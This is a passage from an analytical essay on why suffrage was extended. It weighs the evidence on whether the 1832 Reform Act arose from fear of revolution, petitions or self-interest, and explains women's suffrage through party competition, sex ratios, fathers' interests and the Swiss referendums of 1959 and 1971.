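The objection is a useful warning against projecting modern views onto the reformers. Almost everyone in a modern democracy thinks it is wrong to deny people the vote for being poor, but most of the people who ended that exclusion did not. Gladstone wanted to give the vote to a select portion of the working class, and Mill wanted a literacy test and extra votes for graduates. Of the reformers quoted here, only the Chartists believed in anything like equal votes for all men, and they had no power to grant them.

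But the objection does not show that values had no effect beforehand. Baines, Gladstone and Mill all made their case before the Hyde Park disturbance of 1866. Limited conviction probably helped to produce a limited reform, which then made the next one seem less alarming. In 1864 a Conservative MP said that Baines's modest £6 bill risked "domestic revolution". By 1867 his own party had passed a much wider reform, and in 1884 Parliament extended the same terms to the countryside. Nobody can measure how far opinion moved at each step, because there were no opinion polls.

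### Conviction or cover?

Politicians offer moral reasons for whatever suits them, so a speech is weak evidence of conviction. Conviction is a better explanation when people support a reform at some loss to themselves, begin before there is any pressure to do so, and continue after the pressure has gone.

The Conservatives on Baines's list lost nothing by telling voters that they favoured a moderate extension of the vote. When Baines proposed one, Gladstone described their side of the House as unanimous against it.

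Gladstone himself is a better example, though not a perfect one. He spoke when there was almost no agitation, and he annoyed much of his own party. The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported that he had "exploded a mine" among the Liberals. But the bill could not pass and an election was approaching, and one Conservative accused him of giving it "safe, indefinite, and worthless support". In 1866 he took a real risk when he and Russell staked their government on a reform bill and lost office. Even then, they could hope that the new voters would be grateful.

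A politician who speaks for reform before the pressure starts may still be motivated by fear of future unrest. Gladstone told the Commons in 1864 that it was better to prevent agitation by the working classes through wise measures than to wait for it. He seems to have both feared unrest and sincerely wanted justice.

The hardest thing to check in this case is whether support outlasts the pressure. Once working men could vote, they could punish any party that tried to exclude them again, so they could have kept the vote even if no one in power still believed they should have it. Testing whether conviction lasts by itself requires a group that could not have punished people for changing their minds.

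## Did fear of revolution cause the reforms? Evidence from 1832 and across countries

Politicians' speeches rarely show whether they acted from conviction or fear, so several economists and political scientists have studied votes instead. Most of their work concerns the Reform Act of 1832, because some parts of England had far more rioting before it than others. If fear of revolution produced the Act, the MPs and voters who lived closest to the unrest should have been the most willing to support it.

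### From one vote to the Days of May

In August 1830 farm labourers near Sevenoaks in Kent began a wave of riots that spread across southern and eastern England. They burned haystacks, smashed the threshing machines that were replacing them and demanded money and food. Farmers and clergymen received threatening letters signed by an invented "Captain Swing", which gave the Swing riots their name. The riots peaked in November, the month Grey took office, and ended in the spring of 1831.

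The Swing riots were almost over when the first reform bill won its main Commons vote by a majority of one in March 1831, and when reformers won the election that followed. The next serious violence was in towns, where crowds rioted in Nottingham, Derby and Bristol after the Lords rejected the second bill in October.

The last crisis came in May 1832. The Lords had given the third bill a majority of only nine, and Grey resigned when the king would not promise to create enough new lords to carry it. The king turned to the Duke of Wellington, who opposed reform. During the "Days of May", huge meetings and disturbances took place in the Midlands and the North, and reformers used the slogan "To stop the Duke, go for gold" to urge people to empty their bank accounts. Wellington could not form a government, the king gave Grey the promise he had wanted, and the Lords let the bill through.

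The Days of May seem to fit Acemoglu and Robinson's model better than any other episode in the story. They are also the hardest to test, because the decision lay with one king and a few party leaders. The statistical studies cover the election and the March vote, where researchers can compare hundreds of constituencies and MPs.

### The Swing riots and the 1831 election

Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 Swing riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies, finding an average of 9.5. They compared these counts with the share of seats that reformers (Grey's Whigs and a few Radicals) won in 1831. They adjusted for how each place had voted in 1826 and for features such as its population, its main occupations and whether a patron controlled it.

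Between the elections of 1830 and 1831, reformers' average share of a constituency's seats rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent. Their share was 0.47 percentage points higher for each additional riot nearby, so the quarter of constituencies with the most riots gave reformers about 5.2 points more than the quarter with the fewest. That is less than two fifths of the 13.7-point overall rise, though Aidt and Franck describe it as about half.

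Local poverty, for example, could have caused both rioting and support for reform. Aidt and Franck therefore compared constituencies by their travel time from Sevenoaks, because the riots spread from there along the main roads and places further away had fewer of them. If travel time affected the election only through the number of riots, then the riots caused the differences in voting that are associated with travel time.

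This method gives an effect of 2.53 points per riot, about five times the simpler estimate. Aidt and Franck also matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, and found that the riots raised the reformers' share by about 14 points.

Some of the paper's checks are reassuring. The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before nearly all of them, so these places had not simply always favoured reform. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect.

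The travel-time method is more fragile. Travel time from Sevenoaks largely reflects a place's location, so anything else that moved south-eastern England towards reform that winter could be mistaken for an effect of the riots. When Aidt and Franck also adjusted for latitude and longitude, too little variation in travel time remained to predict the number of riots reliably. The estimated effect of the riots stayed statistically significant, but its size became very uncertain.

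### Would the bill have failed without the riots?

Aidt and Franck conclude that without the riots, the reformers would not have won their majority and Parliament would have been reformed only after 1832. In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, Saiegh (2024) rejects this conclusion.

Much depends on which estimate is right. The table below applies each one to all the English seats to show what would have happened to the second bill, which passed its main Commons vote in July 1831 by 136 votes. It assumes that each seat the reformers lost would have turned a vote for the bill into a vote against it.

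| Method | Points added to the reformers' average share | Seats won because of the riots | Majority without the riots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison, with adjustments | 4.5 | 22 | 92 |
| Matching similar constituencies | 11 | 54 | 28 |
| Travel time from Sevenoaks | 24 | 118 | Defeat by about 100 |

Only the travel-time estimate implies that the bill would have failed without the riots, and that estimate is hard to believe as an average for the whole country. It would mean that, without the riots, the reformers' share would have fallen to about 33 per cent, ten points lower than in 1830, in an election fought largely over their own popular bill.

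Saiegh argues that the travel-time estimate was never an average across all places, because the method gives most weight to places where distance from Sevenoaks made the most difference to the number of riots. One more riot could matter a great deal in one place and not at all in another. His *Online Appendix to “Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization”* repeats the analysis by type of farming. It finds no effect in the cereal-growing areas, where most of the riots took place, and an effect of 6.1 points per riot in the dairy-farming areas. Both groups of constituencies are small, so neither figure is precise, but a single number clearly doesn't describe both areas well. The riots also helped reformers mainly where no sitting MP was standing again.

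Saiegh calculates that riots gained the reformers between 23 and 30 seats, or 46 if riots up to 50 kilometres away are included. Losing 46 seats would have cut the government's majority by 92, less than its average majority of 96.5 in votes on reform. An average can hide close votes, so the appendix also examines 36 votes on the bill's details in the summer of 1831. Losing 26 seats could have reversed only six of the government's victories in these votes, five of them about the treatment of particular boroughs.

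Saiegh is probably right that the bill would have passed the Commons anyway, but it is less clear whether it would have become law in 1832. Grey had asked for an election because he thought a bare majority would be too weak to overcome the Lords. Losing 46 seats would have left him with a majority of 44, and the king might then have found it easier to refuse him the following May.

### Fear of revolution or demand for police?

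Even if the riots led more voters to support reformers, those voters may not have feared a revolution. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, suggest that the voters wanted better protection for their property. Few places outside London had professional police in 1830. Landowners served in part-time cavalry units, paid into private associations that prosecuted criminals, and bore their own losses when a barn burned down. Many still opposed a professional force because they expected the Crown to control it. On this account, the riots made the old arrangement too expensive, and reform made a police force acceptable by giving taxpayers' representatives control over its budget.

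Among 119 towns that had no professional police before 1836, those with at least one captured Swing rioter within 10 kilometres later spent about 35 per cent more per person on their new forces, although the difference is only weakly significant.

Another comes from the vote that brought down Wellington's government in November 1830 and put Grey in office. MPs for counties with more riots were more likely to vote against Wellington, who had been slow to act against the rioters. Sir Edward Knatchbull of Kent, who led the rebels in Wellington's party, opposed parliamentary reform, so he was almost certainly not trying to prevent a revolution by extending the franchise.

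Cox and colleagues also looked for fear directly. MPs who had experienced more Swing riots were no more likely to use words such as "mob" and "insurrection" when they debated reform. Of the 86 MPs for English counties, modern biographies describe only five as both fearing revolution and supporting reform, and these five did not tend to come from the counties with more riots. Five cases are too few to show much of a pattern, and a frightened landowner might have hidden his fear. But this evidence at least tests what people felt, which Aidt and Franck infer only from how they voted.

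Police reform was barely discussed in the 1831 election, which weakens the policing explanation. Cox and colleagues suggest that voters may instead have been rewarding Grey's government for suppressing the riots. Aidt and Franck had already tested a version of this idea, with mixed results. Reformers did better in counties where the courts punished rioters harshly, but worse in counties where the government had set up special courts to try them. Controlling for both did not change the estimated effect of the riots. The riots probably moved some voters towards reform, but nobody has shown whether those voters feared revolution or only more arson.

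### How MPs voted in March 1831

The first bill would have failed in March 1831 if one of its supporters had switched sides. Aidt and Franck's later paper, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, uses this vote to compare unrest, public opinion and self-interest as explanations. It covers the 466 English MPs who voted, of whom 229 supported the bill and 237 opposed it. Irish and Welsh MPs gave the bill its majority. Most of the English MPs followed their party, but 37 Tories voted for the bill and eight Whigs voted against it.

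The measures of protest come from a database that the sociologist Charles Tilly's team compiled from London newspapers and other periodicals. It records 2,726 protests in England and Wales between January 1828 and the vote, with about 1.2 million participants, of whom 8 per cent took part in violent events. Aidt and Franck counted how many people in each MP's county had joined rural riots, urban riots, and peaceful meetings and demonstrations about reform. For each constituency, they also subtracted the number of petitions against reform from the number in favour.

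They measured each MP's self-interest by whether the bill would abolish his constituency, whether a patron controlled it, and how many seats his county as a whole would gain or lose. They also noted whether he sat for a county, because the bill gave the counties more seats and gave the vote there to tenants whose votes landlords could influence.

A statistical model then estimated how each of these changed an MP's chance of supporting the bill, holding his party and several other characteristics constant.

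| Change in what the MP faced | Effect when tested separately | Effect when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 more people in urban violence | +24 points | +5.5 points, not significant |
| 10,000 more people in rural violence | −19 points, not significant | −20 points, not significant |
| 10,000 more people in peaceful protest about reform | +2.5 points | +1.9 points |
| One more petition in favour | +2.7 points | +2.3 points |

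The figure for urban violence is so large partly because it is for 10,000 rioters, while the average MP's county had about 1,500. To make the measures easier to compare, Aidt and Franck calculated how many English MPs would have supported the bill if all of them had faced a fairly low level of each kind of pressure, and how many if all of them had faced a fairly high level. The number rises from 222 to 232 with urban violence, from 221 to 231 with petitions, and from 224 to 227 with peaceful protest. Any of these increases could have decided the vote, since the margin was one MP.

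By this calculation, urban violence mattered as much as petitions and more than peaceful protest. Petitions and peaceful protest matter more than urban violence only when the model includes all the variables at once, and even then the evidence for them is fairly weak until Aidt and Franck drop the variables that explain little.

There are good reasons why petitions might have had more influence. In a petition, an MP's constituents told him what they wanted him to do. Riots were usually about wages or other grievances, and he could respond to them by asking for troops instead of supporting a wider electorate. Many MPs also spent that winter in London, far from where rioters were burning haystacks.

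But part of the result may come from how the data were collected. Aidt and Franck measured petitions by constituency but violence only by county, so the petition figures describe each MP's situation more accurately. If the same large towns had both riots and reform meetings, it would also be hard to separate the effects of the two. The evidence that peaceful pressure mattered is therefore stronger than the evidence that it mattered more than violence.

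Self-interest had a clear effect among county MPs, who were 27 percentage points more likely than other MPs to support the bill. But after controlling for party, MPs whose own constituencies the bill would abolish were not clearly more likely to oppose it. Controlling for party may hide some of the effect of self-interest, since Tories held most of those seats.

### Were petitions persuasion or pressure?

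Aidt and Franck find little sign that petitions went mainly to MPs who already supported reform. Places that sent more petitions had not elected noticeably more reformers in 1830, and their MPs had not been more likely to support the failed reform bills of 1810 and 1822. So petitions probably changed some votes, though this evidence doesn't show how.

Organising a petition takes effort, so an MP can infer from a long list of signatures how strongly people feel. He may conclude that reform is a better idea than he thought, or that he will lose his seat if he opposes it. What a petition shows depends largely on who signed it. Cox and colleagues point out that the most active organisers were people of higher social standing, who usually had the vote. In March 1831, for instance, an MP received a petition for reform from 2,500 freeholders in Nottinghamshire, many of whom could presumably vote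 in county elections. This kind of pressure came from existing voters, some of whom were acting as allies of people without the vote.

Cox and colleagues found that constituencies with more Swing riots nearby did not send significantly more petitions for reform, which suggests the petitions did not simply reflect fear of unrest.

The clearest evidence of persuasion would be petitions changing the votes of MPs whom a patron had chosen, because those MPs had few voters to fear. Even if every MP thought only of his seat, that would not explain why so many existing voters wanted reform. Some wanted sewers, cheaper government or representation for industry, as in the earlier explanations, and some may have thought the old system unjust.

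### The rioters did not get the vote

The farm labourers who rioted did not gain the vote in 1832, and most had to wait until 1884. Grey's government crushed the riots. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé counted 19 people executed and nearly 500 sent to penal colonies in Australia. The Act also took the vote from many poor men who had been entitled to vote in a borough but lived outside it. The electorate shrank in about a third of the boroughs that kept seats in Parliament.

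This fits poorly with the theory that the rich share power with the people they fear, especially since the riots had ended more than a year before the Act passed.

Aidt and Franck reply that the labourers could not overthrow the government alone, but voters feared that Radical leaders and discontented middle-class people might use the labourers' riots to start a revolution. Giving the middle class the vote would split such an alliance, and the *Poor Man's Guardian* accused the government of doing this. This explanation also fits the Days of May, when middle-class organisations helped bring out the crowds.

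The reply is reasonable, but it implies that unrest should have mattered most where middle-class reformers could take charge of it. MPs responded to violence in towns but not in the countryside, which fits this prediction. The 1831 election fits it less well, because the riots that seem to have influenced voters were by labourers with no national organisation and few clear political demands.

Bond prices are another measure of how dangerous the situation seemed, since investors lose money if they misjudge it. When investors think a government has become riskier, the price of its bonds falls and their yield, the return to a new buyer, rises. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* summarises work by Dasgupta and Ziblatt (2015), who found that the yield on British government bonds rose before the Act and fell back immediately after it passed. They see this as support for the threat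 explanation.

Investors were evidently worried, but a long deadlock between the Commons, the Lords and the king would have worried them too. Dasgupta and Ziblatt also found that yields fell after the government suppressed Chartist agitation. The end of a crisis seems to have reassured investors whether it came through reform or repression. If so, bond yields can show that people in power faced a crisis, but not why they responded by extending the vote in 1832 and by using force in the 1840s.

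### Revolutions next door

One Act in one country cannot show whether fear usually leads to reform. Comparing countries is difficult because a government's own behaviour affects how much unrest it faces. Promising reform, for example, may calm protesters or encourage them. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014), which covers Europe from 1820 to 1938, avoids some of this difficulty by looking at revolutions in other countries. These frighten a government, but it usually did little to cause them.

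According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with a 75 per cent increase in the odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. For a country with a 5 per cent chance of reform in a normal year, that would mean a chance of about 8 per cent. The link was stronger between countries that were close together or spoke related languages.

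Fear is one explanation for this pattern, but news of a revolution also spreads arguments, and a shared language helps pamphlets travel as much as rumours. Neighbouring countries also often suffer the same shocks. Poor harvests raised food prices across much of Europe before the revolutions of 1848, and the revolutions of 1917–19 came at the end of a world war. The result is good evidence that upheaval abroad made reform more likely, but weaker evidence that rulers reformed to prevent a revolution at home.

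The link may also hold outside nineteenth-century Europe. Democratic Audit also describes a study of sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, in which Aidt and Leon used riots within each country to measure the threat and again linked it to democratic change.

In *Conquered or Granted?*, Adam Przeworski (2009) studies voting rules around the world since countries first set up representative institutions. He concludes that poorer men generally won the vote through the threat of unrest, while women's suffrage followed a different pattern. This is important support for the threat explanation because it does not depend on a few countries chosen to illustrate the theory. But studies on this scale have to use simple measures of unrest, which often combine riots with strikes and demonstrations. The British evidence suggests that peaceful and violent protest can work in different ways, so researchers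 cannot use a combined count to tell whether fear or persuasion led to reform.

Daniel Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake* traces many democratizations to rulers' mistakes. In his account, rulers often call an election or start a war that they expect to win, and then lose it. Others ignore protests until it is too late, or begin a small reform that they cannot control. If such mistakes are common, unrest could predict reform even when nobody in power decided to offer the vote as a concession.

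Wellington made a mistake of this kind. In November 1830, at the height of the Swing riots, he told the Lords that the system of representation could hardly be improved and that he would resist any attempt to change it. He lost office within two weeks and was replaced by Grey, who was committed to reform. Grey's decisions were much more deliberate, so the Act of 1832 involved a choice by its supporters as well as Wellington's mistake.

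### Soldiers and settlers

People without the vote can also have something that those in power need. Cox and colleagues compare the vote to the voting shares a company sells to investors, who will not invest without some control over how the company uses their money. They mention earlier theories in which rulers offer the vote in return for help with a war or for settling new land.

A government at war needs soldiers, and they have more reason to fight for a country they will help to govern. A promise to pay them after the war has the same commitment problem as a promise to rioters, because the government no longer needs the soldiers once it has won.

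Britain's Act of 1918 fits this explanation in several ways. It became law in February, during the war. The old rules required voters to have lived in the same place for a year, which would have excluded many soldiers. The new ones let men who had served in the war vote from the age of 19, and denied the vote to most conscientious objectors for five years after the war. But Britain had been conscripting men since 1916, so it did not depend on volunteers. The Russian revolutions of 1917 had also given governments a new reason to fear their own workers. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war led to suffrage reform across Europe, but the First World War brought war and revolution so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

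In the early United States, the vote spread with little threat of revolution or need for soldiers. The new western states had plenty of land and too few people. The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff (2005) argue that existing residents wanted settlers because a larger population would raise the value of their land and share the cost of roads and government. A family moving west could choose between several states, so a state that offered the vote had an advantage. Nearly all the states that joined the original thirteen let men vote without owning property, although a few required them to have paid tax. Wisconsin's 1848 constitution even gave the vote to immigrants who had only declared that they intended to become citizens.

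Existing voters there also risked less by sharing the vote than those in Britain did. Land was cheap and many families owned some, so new voters had less to gain from heavy taxes on their neighbours. In terms of the five-person example, admitting them would hardly have changed the median voter's income.

The settlers had bargaining power because they could go elsewhere, but this helped only the people the states wanted to attract. Most of the new states barred Black men from voting, and Indiana and Oregon wrote constitutions that forbade Black people to settle there.

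## Women's suffrage: reform without a credible threat of revolution

Women could not plausibly overthrow a government, so men could refuse them the vote without fearing a revolution. But women who gained the vote could use it to reward or punish politicians, as working men could. The threat of revolution therefore cannot explain women's suffrage, but the other three explanations still could.

British suffragettes broke windows and burned empty buildings in the years before the First World War, but they stopped when the war began, more than three years before Parliament gave women the vote. *Men, Women, and the Ballot* (Braun and Kvasnicka, 2010) points out that even Acemoglu and Robinson accept that fear of revolution played no part in this reform.

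Men also had less reason to worry that women's suffrage would change taxes. If each person in the five-person example is a man whose wife has the same income, the median voter has an income of 20 and wants the same tax whether the five men or all ten people vote. That is why Acemoglu and Robinson make an exception for women's suffrage and credit it to "social values", in a remark that Przeworski quotes in *Conquered or Granted?*. The example shows why men had less reason to oppose the reform, but not why they would support it. Each man's vote still lost about half its weight, and Acemoglu and Robinson do not test whether men's values changed, because they did not design their model for women.

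Przeworski argues that once poorer men had won the vote, the parties competing for power wanted women's votes and treated women's suffrage "as an instrument of electoral competition". His statistics leave out the United States, where each state had its own rules.

### Parties that expected women's votes

In *Women & the Vote*, the political scientist Dawn Teele (2020) makes the electoral argument in more detail. Teele begins by grouping 177 countries by how women came to vote. The shares below add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because of rounding.

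| Route | Share of countries | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 44% | Some men could vote first, and women followed later |
| Imposed | 28% | A colonial power or a foreign occupier introduced women's suffrage |
| Universal | 15% | Men and women gained the vote together |
| Hybrid | 14% | Some men could vote early on, and a new constitution later included everyone, often after a dictatorship |

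Her electoral argument applies only to countries that took the gradual route. Fewer than half of all countries did, but they include most of those in Europe and the Americas.

In Teele's account, a party extends the vote to women only if, like the industrialists who recruited factory workers, it is in danger of losing and believes that the new voters will, on average, support it. She adds that the suffrage movement helps to form this belief, because politicians can see which women are campaigning and what they want, and that its organisation can later bring women to the polls.

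This would explain why some legislatures rejected women's suffrage and then accepted it a session later. Teele's example is Quebec, where the Liberals hoped in 1939 that women's votes would help them win. It would also explain why conservatives often supported reform. In 32 countries that Teele has information on, the head of state at the time of reform was about equally likely to be on the left, in the centre or on the right. Chilean conservatives thought the Catholic Church had a "feminine reserve" of women who would vote for them. In 1907 Norway gave the vote only to women with property, and Britain's 1918 Act left out younger and poorer women. Teele argues that conservative parties insisted on these limits to exclude women who would have voted against them.

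Braun and Kvasnicka doubt that any party could expect to gain much from women's suffrage, since women belonged to every class and religion. Teele can reply that parties acted on what they believed, true or not. But a historian who knows how a party behaved can usually find a belief that would justify its behavior. The most useful cases for testing Teele's explanation are therefore parties that supported women's suffrage while expecting to lose by it.

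The Swiss Social Democrats may have supported women's suffrage because they expected to gain votes. According to the Swiss Parliament, they were the first Swiss party to support it, in 1904. Yet Rielle (2010) reports in *«Der Staat, das ist der Mann»* that in 1959 the reform's supporters, with the Social Democrats prominent among them, told men not to fear upheaval because women leaned to the right. They may have said so only to calm conservative voters. But University of Basel researchers found in *Women's suffrage better level of education fewer weddings* that the party does not seem to have won more seats in the cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states, after women could vote. If the party did support suffrage for electoral gain, it seems to have misjudged the effect for more than half a century.

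Women's influence at the polls also varied. The political scientist Mona Morgan-Collins argues that newly enfranchised women voted at rates close to men's only where everyone had strong reasons to vote. Elsewhere, politicians could keep neglecting women even after the reform.

How much the women's movement contributed is harder to establish. Nobody has good figures on the size of suffrage movements across countries, and Turkey extended the vote to women without a large one. Teele thinks movements tended to be weaker where all men could already vote. Reform there would have had to include all women, and many upper-class women cared more about their class privileges than about voting.

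### Allies with votes of their own

In American states, parties could have an electoral reason to support women's suffrage without having to guess how women would vote. In a 2013 book, the political scientist Corrine McConnaughy distinguishes two ways parties come to extend the vote. In strategic enfranchisement, a party admits new voters because it expects their support. In programmatic enfranchisement, it does so because some of its existing voters demand it.

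McConnaughy thinks strategic enfranchisement is rare because it requires three conditions that seldom occur together. A party must know that the new voters will support it as a bloc, be in danger of losing without them, and hold enough seats to pass the reform alone, since its opponents will resist. Changing a state's voting rules often took a two-thirds vote in both legislative chambers, sometimes in two successive legislatures, followed by a referendum, and a party strong enough to achieve that is not usually in danger of losing.

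The Republicans met all three conditions when they gave Black men the vote after the Civil War. Their candidate Ulysses Grant won several states by less than 3 per cent in 1868, but they held three quarters of the House of Representatives and nearly four fifths of the Senate. They could also count on Black voters' loyalty, whereas women were a much less predictable bloc.

Suppose a party leads its rival by 52 votes to 48, and five of its voters belong to a farmers' organisation. If the organisation threatens to run its own candidates unless women get the vote, the party could lose by 48 to 47. It now has a reason to support women's suffrage even if it expects women to split their votes evenly between the two parties. The farmers have influence as allies because their threat to leave is believable. If they only endorsed suffrage, the party could ignore them without losing votes.

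An organisation might make such a demand because it has women members, or because equal rights fit the cause it already promotes. Small third parties have similar reasons and can take votes from a major party directly. Colorado had a strong third party, the Populists, when its men approved women's suffrage in 1893.

This matters for moral persuasion because it means fewer people have to be convinced. A minority can be enough if its votes can decide which party wins and it cares enough about women's suffrage to change its vote.

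Most states also required a referendum, in which support from a minority of voters was not enough. Between 1870 and 1910, according to figures that Braun and Kvasnicka cite, suffragists ran 480 campaigns in 33 states and territories to persuade legislatures to put the question to voters. They obtained 17 referendums in 11 states and won two.

These defeats show that support among men was too weak to overcome organised opposition, but not that most men had made up their minds against women's suffrage. McConnaughy shows that parties had a great deal of control over referendums. They influenced the date and the wording, printed and distributed ballots, and decided where people voted. They could put women's suffrage on the same ballot as a ban on alcohol, which brought out men who expected women to support such bans. A legislator could therefore vote for women's suffrage, take the credit and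 rely on the referendum to defeat it. Brewers sometimes organised campaigns against women's suffrage too.

### Where women were scarce

The early victories were nearly all in the West. Wyoming's territorial legislature gave women the vote in 1869, and ten of the first 12 states and territories to do so, all by 1914, were western. The suffrage movement was no stronger there than elsewhere. Its national organisations had their headquarters in the East, and its membership relative to population was about the same in the West as in the South, where it had the least success.

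Braun and Kvasnicka's explanation is that the West had few women. In 1870 the average western state or territory had 330 men aged 15 to 49 for every 100 women of the same age, compared with 126 in the Midwest, 95 in the Northeast and 93 in the South. At the western ratio, women would have been less than a quarter of voters, so men who worried about what women might do with the vote took less of a risk in granting it.

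To test this, Braun and Kvasnicka followed the 48 mainland states and territories from 1866 to 1919 and estimated what affected the chance that one without women's suffrage would adopt it in a given year. In the simplest version, which adjusts only for the period, each additional man per 100 women raised that chance by 0.6 per cent. In the fullest version, which also adjusts for factors including race, religion, wealth, industry, women's schooling and region, the increase was almost 4 per cent.

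The effect had the same direction in every reported check, but its size is much less certain. In 1910 the West had 38 more men per 100 women than the Midwest. By the simplest estimate, this difference would make a western state about 1.3 times as likely as a midwestern one to adopt women's suffrage in a given year, and by the fullest estimate about four times as likely.

Men may have had other reasons to give women the vote where women were scarce. Some western legislators hoped it would attract women from the East, as earlier states had offered the vote to attract settlers. Wives who were hard to replace may also have had more influence over their husbands. Braun and Kvasnicka find little support for the popular idea that frontier life made men more egalitarian. Several eastern states had given married women property rights well before western ones did.

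The shortage of women explains where reform came early better than why it spread. Most of the 17 states that adopted women's suffrage between 1917 and 1919 were in the Midwest, where by 1910 there were only about 112 men for every 100 women. In Braun and Kvasnicka's simplest model, a state with the same ratio of men to women was about ten times as likely to adopt women's suffrage in a given year after 1914 as between 1900 and 1914, and about 60 times as likely as before 1885. Something had changed across the whole country, possibly the spread of democratic and egalitarian ideas, which Braun and Kvasnicka mention, but their model cannot separate this from the war or from competition between the national parties.

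### Fathers and daughters

Men might also have gained something as fathers. Doepke and Tertilt (2009) develop this idea in *Women's Liberation* to explain why men gave married women legal rights in the nineteenth century. Their model isn't about the vote, but the decision was similar because parliaments elected only by men passed these laws. Before 1830 a married woman in England or the United States could not own property, make contracts or keep her own earnings. England let mothers seek custody of young children in 1839, opened divorce to both sexes in 1857 and passed the first of its married women's property laws in 1870.

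In the model, a husband would prefer his wife to have no rights, because he loses whatever she gains in bargaining with him. But he wants his daughters to have bargaining power with their husbands. He also wants his children to marry well-educated people. The model assumes that mothers care more than fathers about children's welfare, so families educate their children better when mothers have more say. The law must treat all wives alike, so he has to weigh what he loses as a husband against what he gains as a father.

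Suppose a new law would make a father share power with his wife, which he counts as a loss of 10. The law would also strengthen his daughter's position, which he values at 4, and give his children better-educated spouses, which he values at 3. The gains total only 7, so he votes against it. If industry then makes schooling twice as valuable and both gains double, they total 14 and he votes for it, although he likes sharing power no more than before.

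Doepke and Tertilt support this with parliamentary debates and newspaper editorials, in which arguments about husbands' rights gradually gave way to arguments about children's needs. American states with more girls in school and more people in towns were also the first to reform their property laws. Even in 1920 only about 5 per cent of married American women were in the labour force, so the timing fits poorly with the rival explanation that wives gained rights because they were going out to work.

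The theory extends most naturally to votes about schools. Kentucky let some women vote in school elections in 1838, and England let women vote for school boards, and sit on them, from 1870. The theory explains the parliamentary vote much less well, because a father could protect his daughter from her husband without letting her help choose the government. British fathers had strong reasons to protect their daughters' property by 1870, but Parliament did not give women the vote in parliamentary elections until 1918.

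A father's concern for his daughter is also an unusual kind of self-interest. Doepke and Tertilt cite two studies finding that the number of daughters a man has influences his political views. One could say that men were pursuing their families' interests, or that they learned to see an injustice because it affected someone they loved. Either way, women had an advantage that working men without the vote lacked, since few mill owners had a mill worker in the family.

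### Swiss men vote twice

Switzerland allows a closer look at men's opinions, because the same question went to male voters across the whole country twice, 12 years apart.

Members of the Swiss parliament first proposed women's suffrage in 1913. The government, the Federal Council, avoided the matter for almost forty years, despite a petition with 250,000 signatures. In the 1950s, the government wanted to make civil defence service compulsory for women. Campaigners replied that there should be "no duties without rights" and threatened to turn the public against the plan. The government briefly needed women's cooperation, as it needs soldiers' cooperation in wartime, and nine days before the referendum on civil defence it proposed giving women the vote.

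Both chambers of parliament approved the proposal by more than two to one. According to Rielle, many opponents voted for it or abstained because they wanted a referendum to settle the question, and some openly hoped that a defeat would keep the issue off the agenda for years. McConnaughy describes the same manoeuvre in American states. Opponents told voters that women did no military service, that most did not want the vote and that politics would spoil their character. In February 1959 men rejected the reform by two to one.

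The table shows the percentage of valid votes in favour in some cantons. The 1959 results come from the Bundesamt für Statistik's *Bundesbeschluss über die Einführung des Frauenstimm- und -wahlrechts in eidgenössischen Angelegenheiten*, and the 1971 results come from its map of the second vote.

| Canton | 1959 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Neuchâtel | 52.2% | 82.0% |
| Vaud | 51.3% | 83.9% |
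| Zurich | 36.2% | 66.8% |
| Bern | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Valais | 30.5% | 79.9% |
| Lucerne | 21.3% | 62.7% |
| Uri | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Appenzell Innerrhoden | 4.9% | 28.9% |
| All of Switzerland | 33.1% | 65.7% |

Much of the pressure for a second vote came from abroad. In 1968 the government planned to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with a reservation that would let Switzerland keep excluding women. Protests followed (Rielle 2010, *Das Ende der Männerdemokratie*), and in 1969 one chamber of parliament blocked the plan. That March, 5,000 women and some men marched on Bern to demand the vote. Parliament approved the new suffrage proposal with no votes against, and every national party supported it.

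Opponents were quieter this time. *Am 7. Februar 1971 macht die Schweiz einen grossen demokratischen Schritt*, the introduction to a history of the reform, explains that women would probably soon be voters and nobody wanted to offend them. Politicians can thus fear being voted out by people who cannot yet vote, if they expect those people to get the vote.

An ordinary man had no such worry, because he held no office and his ballot was secret. Opponents staying at home cannot explain the result either, because the number of Yes votes rose from about 324,000 in 1959 to the 621,109 that the Bundesrat (1971) reported. Some of the additional votes came from men who had been too young to vote in 1959. But even if these men were a quarter of the voters in 1971 and all voted Yes, they would account for only about 236,000 of the extra 297,000 votes. Many older men must have changed their minds, or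 voted Yes after staying at home in 1959.

One possible reason Swiss men became more willing to give women the vote is that they had seen women vote. Vaud's men gave women the vote in cantonal affairs on the day of the 1959 national referendum, and about ten cantons had done so by 1971. In the ten that Rielle lists, the Yes share rose by an average of 37 percentage points between the 1959 and 1971 referendums, compared with 28 points in the others. Men in those ten cantons may have seen that women's voting was harmless, or they may have been changing their minds anyway and changed their local rules first. In Vaud, Neuchâtel and Geneva, the three cantons with the longest experience of women voting, the Yes share rose by only about 31 points, though it started higher and had less room to rise.

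*How Vatican II influenced female enfranchisement* (2017) provides better evidence that convictions changed. It uses Swiss voting data from 1919 to 1984 to study the effect of the Second Vatican Council of 1962–65, at which the world's Catholic bishops revised much of the Church's teaching. After the council, support for women's suffrage rose in Catholic municipalities relative to Protestant ones. Changes that affected all Swiss men equally, such as embarrassment about being almost the last country in Europe to exclude women, cannot explain this difference. The council did not offer Catholic men anything in exchange for their votes, so the most natural explanation is that their view of what was right changed.

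The effect varied among mainly Catholic cantons. Support rose by 49 points in Valais and 41 in Lucerne, but by only 22 in Uri and 24 in Appenzell Innerrhoden, which both still voted No. A change in the Church's teaching also differs from the public argument that Mill and Gladstone relied on, since some men may simply have followed their priests. Others may have followed their party, because all the national parties recommended a Yes in 1971.

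### How much is left for conviction

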